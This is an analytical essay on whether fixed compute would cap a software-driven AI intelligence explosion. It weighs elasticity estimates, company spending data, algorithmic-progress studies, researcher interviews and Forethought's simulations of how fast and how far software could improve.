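### What a ceiling would and would not rule out

A ceiling can still be far above today's pace. Suppose that ρ is −0.2, the weights are equal, λ is 1 and r is 1.5, near the middle of those estimates. If automation suddenly multiplied research labour by a thousand, software progress would become about ten times as fast. It would immediately begin to slow, because s would have fallen to 0.2, so r would have to be above 5 to keep progress accelerating.

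If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace, this burst would make software roughly 90 times as efficient in about 11 months, a gain that would take nearly two and a half years at today's pace. After those 11 months, the pace would be back to where it started, so the burst would be a large speed-up but not a software-only singularity.

People who expect a bottleneck can still expect rapid progress. A reader of an Epoch AI newsletter pointed out that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence, already assumes that experiment compute will be a major bottleneck. The newsletter's author agreed that the wording had been vague, and said the important question is how much the compute shortage changes the probability of an intelligence explosion. The author also wanted to count the compute used to train new models, because a shortage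 of it can slow progress even when experiments need little compute.

### Davidson's reply

In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson called expensive experiments the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration, though not a decisive one. He also described an extreme version of a view common among economists, in which no amount of labour could make progress more than two or three times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, this limit would imply a ρ between −1 and about −0.6.

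Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note. Davidson accepts that estimates of ρ from the wider economy, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace, but disputes that these estimates apply to AI research. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck makes a modest difference when labour is 10 to 1,000 times today's level and a very large difference when it is 100,000 times today's level.

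Even so, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 10–40%. The definition was demanding, requiring effective training compute to rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At today's pace that would take more than six years, so progress would have to average over six times that pace. The manufacturing estimate implies a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, which would rule it out. Davidson was not sure the two sides disagreed about the conclusion, and Erdil and Barnett could also call an event with a 10–40% chance unlikely.

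### Are other industries a good guide?

Three of Davidson's objections concern the economic estimates. The simplest is that σ is hard to measure in any industry, because the data are poor and many things change at once. This makes the estimates less certain, but it doesn't show that they are too low. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ directly at AI companies, but their results support opposite conclusions depending on how they model experiments.

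A more specific objection is that most estimates cover short periods, and those covering longer periods tend to find values of ρ nearer zero. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that a sudden influx of workers is hard to use with existing equipment, but that over time people invent production methods that suit the new ratio of workers to equipment. In the economy this adjustment takes years or decades. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, so the short-run bottleneck might hardly matter.

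Companies usually adapt to a new balance of inputs partly by buying different equipment. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers could change their methods but not their hardware. Even if they raised ρ to zero, with equal weights r would still have to be above 2 for the acceleration to continue.

Davidson also gives a toy example, credited to Ryan Greenblatt, to show that labour can in principle replace compute entirely. An unlimited number of AI researchers could work through a neural network's calculations in their heads instead of running the experiment. Davidson acknowledges that this isn't feasible in practice. On a fixed stock of chips it would also be self-defeating, because the AI researchers run on those same chips, and a model uses far more computation to reason through a multiplication than a chip needs to perform it.

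The objection about range is the most damaging to the estimates. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling the labour makes progress 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is zero. Only very good data could distinguish these, yet progress can never exceed 5.7 times its original speed if ρ is −0.4, and has no ceiling if ρ is zero. Nobody knows whether the same formula holds over so wide a range, either.

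But if the formula fails at extreme amounts of labour, it could either underestimate or overestimate progress. Chan and colleagues note that researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and that hardware speed is limited. Work published by Epoch AI adds a separate limit on how much research can run in parallel, which could delay a singularity. A formula without such limits may overestimate what a workforce of millions could achieve.

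### More researchers or better ones?

The economic estimates measure what happens when employers add workers of the same kind. In an intelligence explosion, AI researchers would also become more capable and think faster. Davidson expects compute to constrain these gains less than gains in numbers, and cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

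If that answer is right and holds with a fixed stock of chips, it exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 from the manufacturing estimate, even without AI more capable than the best people. But it is a guess by eight people, and it doesn't show that the gains continue. A brilliant researcher wastes fewer tests, but the company in the earlier example could raise its success rate only from 10% to 100%. Further gains would have to come from more valuable ideas or from conclusions that need no test. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence in research are poorly understood, so neither side can derive the answer from a formula.

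Faster thinking has a clearer limit. It shortens the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves, some of which take weeks or months.

### Is the implied ceiling too low?

Davidson also infers ρ from the ceiling on how much software progress could speed up. If an AI company were given trillions of superintelligent researchers today but no more chips, Davidson finds it implausible that its software would improve less than ten times as fast, and somewhat implausible that it would improve less than 30 times as fast. With equal weights, these ceilings correspond to ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2, so almost all of the economic estimates would be too low for AI research.

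This judgement comes from discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. Davidson's 2023 talk gave some examples. Some experiments fail because of subtle bugs, or don't test what the researchers intended, which more careful planning could have prevented. Others run longer than necessary because nobody is watching the interim results. Researchers could also learn more from each experiment if they spent weeks or months analysing it. A washing machine factory has fewer such opportunities, so an estimate from manufacturing could well exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research.

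A sceptic can accept everything on this list and still believe in a low ceiling. Removing bugs and stopping runs early each save a limited share of compute. If half of a company's experiment compute were wasted, eliminating the waste would double the number of useful experiments once. A tenfold gain would require several such savings multiplied together, or much better ideas. Davidson thinks accepting a low ceiling is a viable position that deserves more work. The ρ inferred from a given ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a ceiling of about 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12.

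### Routes that need few experiments

The CES function with a negative ρ treats research as only as strong as its weakest link. Davidson proposes instead that there are several routes to superintelligence and only one has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the scaffolding around existing models, or use models to generate better training data. Each route would have its own ρ, and automated researchers would concentrate on the one that made the best use of their labour. Davidson lists his objections roughly from least to most important, and this one comes last.

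There is some evidence that researchers can improve AI without large experiments. In his 2023 talk, Davidson described research on improvements made after the main training run, including prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding. A single technique often improved performance in a particular area more than using five times as much training compute would have, and sometimes more than using twenty times as much. Researchers developed many of these techniques mainly by thinking of new ways to use existing models, without large experiments. Chan and colleagues also mention approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic progress that requires no experiments.

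The best reply comes from a review of past algorithmic improvements by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, which also ran some small tests of its own. In an article for Epoch AI, the team reported that researchers could not simply scale up the largest advances from smaller versions, because developing and validating them had taken large amounts of compute. If that pattern holds, approaches that need few experiments may offer many moderate gains, while the supply of compute still limits the largest ones. A company would also exhaust those approaches sooner if it assigned its whole automated workforce to them.

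### Cheaper experiments

The objection that most changes the mathematics is that compute matters only for running experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. Both inputs to research would then grow during an explosion, even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

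The growth equation then multiplies experiment compute by software efficiency, as it already does for labour. When both inputs double, research effort F doubles, whatever the value of σ. A 1% gain in software efficiency now raises F by 1%, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1. Labour and experiments could be strong complements without stopping the explosion, provided the same improvements reduced the compute needed for each at the same rate.

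With r again at 1.5, λ at 1 and a ceiling of 32, a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency would take about 55 years on fixed chips if each experiment always needed the same amount of compute. This holds even with unlimited labour from the first day, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed constant. If the compute needed per experiment instead fell in step with software efficiency gains, progress would accelerate. A value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 therefore doesn't by itself make Davidson's version of an explosion likely. Much also depends on whether software progress lets the same chips run more experiments.

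A sceptic can answer that researchers learn little from low-compute experiments on models of a fixed capability, and that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better software makes those experiments and the largest runs more efficient by the same factor, so an experiment that used 1% of a company's compute before still uses 1% afterwards, and the company can't run more such experiments.

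Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably. The number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years, which may have hidden some of the effect. But if near-frontier experiments and labour were very strong complements, more researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments.

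## Do experiments have to grow along with the models?

We can't tell from past software progress whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, because staff and compute grew at the same time. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the effects of the two using data on what AI companies pay for each. They reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they counted compute itself or the number of near-frontier experiments it could support.

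### Evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and fitted this equation:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is their pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to pay, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. If so, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not cap the pace of research.

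The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. This adds training compute to the regression as another variable. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

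The same facts can support opposite conclusions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over several years pay stays level and the price of compute halves. Training runs and research compute both grow tenfold, while staff grows by two thirds, so each employee has six times as much compute. If compute itself is what matters, companies responded to a halved price by using six times as much per employee, which suggests that compute readily replaces labour. If near-frontier experiments are what matters, each one has become five times as expensive, because it needs ten times the compute at half the price. Yet companies cut the number of experiments per employee by only 40%, which suggests that their researchers could do little without them.

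Better algorithms can't ease the shortage in the second version, because they make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers learning from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the full size are just as informative, the company gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. But this only multiplies the number of experiments by a constant, which changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. The bottleneck would keep easing only if extrapolation from small runs kept improving.

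Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for hidden influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

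They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the second column, but the 0.89 in the first is below 1, which implies a ceiling on the pace of progress even when compute itself is what counts. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling would be about 300 times today's pace, though the estimate is close enough to 1 that there may be no ceiling. The finding that compute and labour are strong substitutes also depends on how one measures the price of compute.

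### How far to trust the estimates

The figure for research compute is the weakest. *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that the near-frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The data therefore cannot show whether companies ran more or fewer of these experiments as their models grew.

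The same assumption weakens their main argument for the near-frontier version. They reason that if compute itself were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should leave σ unchanged, but σ changes completely. However, research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Adding it could easily change σ whichever version was true.

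Later figures also cast doubt on the ratio. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that companies spend roughly three to nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs, rather than a third as much. Some of the gap is probably because the sources separate research from training differently. An error in the ratio would bias both estimates only if the factor by which it was wrong changed as models grew.

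The other data are patchy too. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took pay figures from financial statements where they could and otherwise pieced them together from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company used each year. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments do.

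### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The best evidence that researchers need large experiments comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component at a time in small models and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. Because the improvements overlapped, a modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as one from before the transformer, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

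They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most did not. The exception was the gain from switching to the transformer from the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and about 350-fold at 2023 levels.

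A correction to the rule for dividing compute between bigger models and more data also became more valuable with scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a training run small enough for modest hardware, total progress since 2012 might be only 20-fold.

This makes good ideas hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a transformative method may look unremarkable in a small test, and that some methods might even do worse at small scale but better at large scale. A company without the compute to test such a method properly would neither discover it nor be able to use it.

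It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the data. They are also sensitive to how well the LSTM was tuned, and they leave out better training data and recent advances in reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, fitted equations to historical models and found that gains that grow with scale made a negligible contribution. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows, because newer methods and larger budgets arrived together in the historical record and their effects are hard to separate, but it is weaker evidence about the size of that advantage today.

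Cunningham and colleagues suggest that so much progress has favoured large scale because developers expected to have more compute each year and so looked for methods that suit large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of the runs they could still do, as academic groups already do. This could allow rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips, but only if enough such methods exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that when progress depends on scale, a larger fixed compute budget may allow much larger gains. If so, a software-only acceleration that began with more chips could go further, even if no more were added.

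### Learning from small runs

Gundlach and colleagues also provide evidence that experiments may not have to grow along with the models. They found the transformer's growing advantage with very small models, by comparing several sizes and looking at the trend. Their figure for 2017 was not far from two earlier estimates, of 60-fold and of 20- to 50-fold. Researchers have a fair chance of seeing a growing advantage if they test an idea at several sizes, though they can easily miss it at a single small size.

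Such extrapolation can fail. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used small models to fit a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. It worked about as well as the later "Chinchilla" rule in the range they had tested, but wasted more and more compute at larger scales, and at the scale of 2023 it would have made training 3.7 times as expensive. Later researchers traced the error to three causes: the small size of the models, a decision to leave some parameters out of the count, and a warm-up phase whose length did not change with the size of the run. More careful analysts could have avoided the last two without more chips, which suggests that part of the difficulty of extrapolation is a shortage of good labour.

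Whether better software helps also depends on why a method fails in small tests. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. If the older models are just not capable enough, better software solves the problem by letting researchers train a model as capable as GPT-3, and test the method on it, with a fraction of the compute originally needed.

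The transformer's advantage seems to depend on the amount of compute, so better software would not reduce the compute needed to test innovations like it. With a fixed stock of chips, however, the largest training run would stop growing too. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from small runs to the largest one, but the gap between them would no longer widen every year as it has until now.

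Experiments at a fixed level of capability do seem to need much less chip time each year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. This is hard to reconcile with the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The results may differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues counted only calculations, whereas training time also falls when programmers keep the chips busier. Either kind of saving lets a company short of chips run more experiments.

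### How much compute past ideas needed

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is the most direct measurement of how experiments have grown. (Erdil's co-author is Matthew Barnett, a different person.) Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in the main phase of training, and estimated how much compute was used for the paper that introduced each one.

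Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. Most of these were more efficient ways to carry out mathematically identical operations, so nobody had to train a model to check that the result was as good, although some needed many chips for a short test. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could still have produced about half of the innovations. Even the transformer, the design whose advantage grows most with scale, was developed on a single machine with eight chips.

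The compute needed for a typical innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed only a negligible amount. Experiments therefore grew, but more slowly than the models. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. At those rates, the compute for a typical innovation, relative to a notable training run, fell by almost 40% a year and would fall to about one-eleventh in five years.

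This makes a software-only singularity more plausible, but the count is biased in that direction because it omits failed experiments, unpublished work inside companies, and most later tests at larger scale. A developer deciding whether to risk a huge training run on a new method may need those later tests more than the original paper. The count is also biased in the other direction, because the researchers had access to ever more compute and little reason to use it sparingly. Peter Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. AI companies could do much to resolve the question by publishing how the size of their own experiments has changed.

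### If experiments grow more slowly than models

Whitfill and Wu's two versions are extremes, and the published innovations suggest something in between. Suppose the effective compute needed for an informative experiment grows as the effective compute of the largest models raised to a power η (eta). Experiments can stay at a fixed capability if η is 0, but must grow in proportion to the largest models if η is 1.

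Take an η of one half. When software becomes 100 times as efficient, an informative experiment has to be ten times as large in effective compute, so the same chips can run ten times as many. Automated labour meanwhile grows 100-fold. If labour and experiments are complements, experiments eventually set the pace, and each 1% gain in software efficiency adds only about 0.5% to research effort. Progress then keeps accelerating only if r is above 2. For other values of η below 1, the condition is:

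r > 1/(1 − η)

Even partial growth in experiments therefore considerably raises the r needed for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, from about 1.2 to 1.9, are high enough if η is below roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the field.

Peter Barnett's trend allows a crude estimate of η. If software efficiency tripled each year for both experiments and full training runs, effective compute grew about 7.6-fold a year for each innovation and about 12-fold for notable models. This gives an η of about 0.8, so r would have to be above 5. That is probably too pessimistic, since some of the extra compute was needed because ideas became harder to find, which r already takes into account, and some was used only because compute was plentiful. But a fall in the compute per experiment relative to training runs does not by itself show that the bottleneck loosens fast enough.

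### Getting more from each chip

Automated researchers could also get more useful results from the same amount of compute. In March 2024, Forethought asked its five interviewees to imagine that each employee of their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. Forethought summarised their estimates of the overall pace as 2 to 20 times normal.

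The table lists each researcher's estimates as multiples of normal speed. Savings from removing bugs, improving design and using smaller runs apply to the experimental part of a project, while savings from better allocation apply to the whole project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better design | Smaller runs | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
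| 2 | About 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | Similar to removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | Massive | Little |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

The disagreement about bugs is partly about what counts as a bug. Coding errors waste little compute in the largest experiments, because researchers usually test those experiments at a smaller scale first. Coding errors matter more in reinforcement learning, where they are common. Avoiding bugs could save much more compute if the term also covers experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question.

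The researchers also disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing and designing experiments. One thought that skilled people already do this nearly as well as possible, that noise in the results limits further improvement, and that past experiments offer limited guidance. Another imagined AI systems that had read all the research literature and shared ideas across the field. A third suggested that a few experiments provide most of the value, so even a modest improvement in choosing them could matter a great deal.

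Companies behind the frontier provide a partial test of whether the main difficulty is choosing which experiments to run. If it is, they should need far fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax devotes a larger share of its research compute to final training runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the comparison inconclusive. Epoch AI argues that learning from the leaders does not remove the need for experimental compute, since MiniMax and Z.ai both still use far more compute on experiments than on final runs.

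Stopping bad experiments early could save more compute than removing bugs. Suppose nine out of ten ideas fail, and an attentive researcher can recognise a failure after a tenth of the run. Testing ten ideas then takes the compute of 1.9 full runs instead of 10, so the same chips can test about five times as many ideas. The saving is smaller if failures become obvious only near the end. Early stopping also carries the same risk as small experiments, because a method whose advantage appears late in training would look like a failure.

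One interviewee expected automated researchers to learn more from each result by keeping a log of every experiment, with the reasons for running it and the lessons from it. Several interviewees thought automated researchers would analyse results faster and choose better experiments to run next. Small experiments would benefit most from extra labour, because writing the code for one often takes longer than running it. A company could then run many more of them, but their value would still depend on whether the results hold at larger scale.

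The interviewees' estimates of these savings do not match their estimates of the overall pace. Researcher 5's four savings multiply to about 1.5, but this researcher expected progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. The difference may reflect growing compute or gains outside experiments. Researcher 3's savings multiply to at least 400, but this researcher expected progress to be 20 times as fast, which suggests that savings overlap or that other constraints start to limit progress. The interviewees also disagreed about what happens later. One expected strongly diminishing returns once the company had used up the readily available improvements, while another thought that a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer, would give abundant labour more to do.

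In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times as much labour would make progress twice as fast if ρ were about −1, and 20 times as fast if ρ were about −0.07. These two values of ρ span almost the whole range in dispute. The interviews are more useful for listing possible savings than for measuring them. Forethought found the five researchers through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. Because their scenario includes growing compute, they would presumably have given lower estimates for a fixed stock of chips.

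### What AI agents achieve on a fixed budget

In July 2026, METR published a study (Cunningham et al.) of how much AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, can achieve as their research budget grows. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents' budget covered the cost of running them and the chips for their experiments. From interviews with human contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

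The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that agents quickly use up the easy improvements, and that spending more to run them currently adds little to research on training.

A shortage of compute does not explain this plateau well, because the compute bottleneck should be unusually weak in this setting. NanoGPT is small enough for researchers to test ideas on the model they are trying to improve, without extrapolating to a larger one, and the growing budget paid for more experiments. The agents METR tested seem to have run short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. However, their curve comes from a single run, and more capable agents might continue well past the point where these stopped.

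## How far and how fast could software go before it ran out?

The agents in METR's NanoGPT study soon ran short of ways to speed up one small model. Software as a whole must have a limit too, because no algorithm will let a pocket calculator do the work of a human expert. So even if software progress did accelerate on fixed chips, the acceleration could be short.

### Simulating an acceleration on fixed chips

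Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how fast and how far software could progress. It uses the scenario that Forethought's five interviewees considered, in which each researcher has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, but it keeps the company's compute constant. In this scenario, nobody pauses the work to understand it or to check that it is safe.

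The table gives the chance that software alone would compress a given amount of AI progress into a shorter period.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

"Progress" in the table means total AI progress, from hardware and software combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half of it in recent years. With chips fixed, software has to supply the hardware half as well, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Effective compute recently grew about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Software alone contributed about 3.2-fold a year, which compounds to a thousandfold in six years.

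How far and how fast software could improve depends largely on three quantities: the initial speed-up when the AI systems start work, the returns to research effort after that, and the distance to the limits of software.

The interviewees' overall guesses imply that software progress would initially be about 10 times as fast, and their guesses about separate savings imply 28 times. Interviews for *AI 2027* about working with less compute imply 21 times. A simple economic model that weights labour and compute equally gives 15 times. In this model, researchers thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only another 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They kept their estimate low because weaker AI systems would already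 have found many of the easy improvements.

They estimated the returns to software research, r, by starting from an estimate for computer vision and adjusting it step by step. Their r already accounts for how much research depends on compute, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

| Step | Median r |
|---|---|
| Historical estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
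| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, which makes acceleration about 60% likely. But each step in the estimate is a judgement, and small changes affect the result. The first adjustment doubles r, as a compromise between experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and productivity studies that suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final median to about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration.

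The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations, whereas a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient (with a range of 100 to a million times) before AI learns as efficiently as people.

Software could also become more efficient than human learning. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, if it processes one a second. If the Chinchilla rule for balancing a language model's size against its training data applied to brains, a model could match a brain with less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. People also spend little of their time studying what their work requires, often from poor material, and the brain had to fit inside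 a skull. Davidson and Houlden multiply guesses for these and other factors, then reduce the total to avoid double counting. They estimate that software could improve by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, or 6 to 16 in all.

Even the low end of that range, a millionfold, far exceeds the estimated 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge they know of no historical gain as large as the one they project. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit, but r could collapse much earlier or hold steady until software is close to the limit.

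### A large speed-up or a lasting acceleration?

The 60% forecast would be about the same if software progress jumped to a new pace and stayed there. An initial speed-up of more than sixfold would then be enough for three years of total progress in one year, and the range for the initial speed-up implies a 60% chance of that. In the simulations, progress speeds up after the initial jump in some runs and slows down in others, and the effects on the forecast roughly cancel out.

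Acceleration matters much more for the four-month forecasts. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 20% instead of 40%, and ten years' progress would be impossible.

With every quantity at its median, the pace of progress rises by only roughly 30% over the first four or five months. By then training is about 70 times as efficient, r has fallen to 1, and progress begins to slow. The first year still brings about four years' worth of total progress, mostly because progress is already fast at the start.

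A millionfold gain in effective compute, or six years of progress, could still change AI a great deal. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that it might bring 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. They think that 30 years of progress in one year would require an entirely new paradigm or software gains of 30 orders of magnitude.

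The simulations set σ at exactly 1, so they put no ceiling on the pace of research. If σ is well below 1, software will likely progress less than they project.

### The time it takes to train a successor

A training run with a given number of calculations won't get faster if the chips stay the same. Training a leading model takes about three months, so waiting for each successor could slow the feedback loop even if researchers had plenty of ideas.

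Davidson examines this problem in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another rough note. A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in less time. Cutting a 100-day run to one day, for instance, would use up a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

Suppose that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, the developer must also halve the length of its training runs, which takes one more doubling of software. The pace then doubles after every six doublings, so progress still accelerates. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios, such as one where a single doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace and the developer now needs two.

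This argument assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025 but training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Runs initially take 100 days | Runs initially take 30 days |
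|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Long training runs roughly triple the time an explosion takes, and shorter ones roughly double it. Davidson concludes that an explosion within ten months is unlikely if training still takes three months when full automation arrives. When Davidson and Houlden added gradually shortening training runs to their simulations, their forecasts hardly changed.

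A developer doesn't have to train each model from scratch. The runs in the table continually train an existing model, and split compute equally between training and the search for better algorithms. Better algorithms make each new calculation more useful, but they can't recover the compute already used on the old model. Improvements to prompts, tools, fine-tuning and the efficiency of running a model can take effect much sooner. Davidson thinks large gains of this kind could allow very fast acceleration without a new model.

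Ord is more doubtful about the quickest loops. An agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes a system good at research. The improvements would probably soon run out unless the underlying model also improved. So although continual post-training shortens the wait between improvements, a developer may still need a new model to continue making them.

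### Faster than exponential, but no singularity

Efficiency can become infinite in Davidson's model only because training time can shrink towards zero. This fits Ord's August 2026 result that growth can be faster than exponential without generation time approaching zero, but can't become a singularity.

One equation with this kind of growth is:

dA/dt = A · log A

Here A is AI capability or efficiency, and log is the natural logarithm. The proportional growth rate is log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. To find out whether A becomes infinite at a finite date, we can add up the time that each small gain takes. The time needed to climb from A₀ to A is:

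t = ∫ dA/(A · log A) = log(log A) − log(log A₀)

This grows without limit, but so slowly that A never becomes infinite in finite time. Solving for A gives A₀ raised to the power e^t, so A squares at regular intervals. If it rises from 10 to 100 in one interval, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after that.

Growth can be fast without a singularity. Starting from 10, A would reach 3 × 10^15 in only 2.7 units of time under dA/dt = A · log A, which has no singularity, but would take about 7.7 units under dA/dt = A^1.1, which has one. A^1.1 exceeds A · log A only after A has grown by more than 14 orders of magnitude, which is near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for how far software could go.

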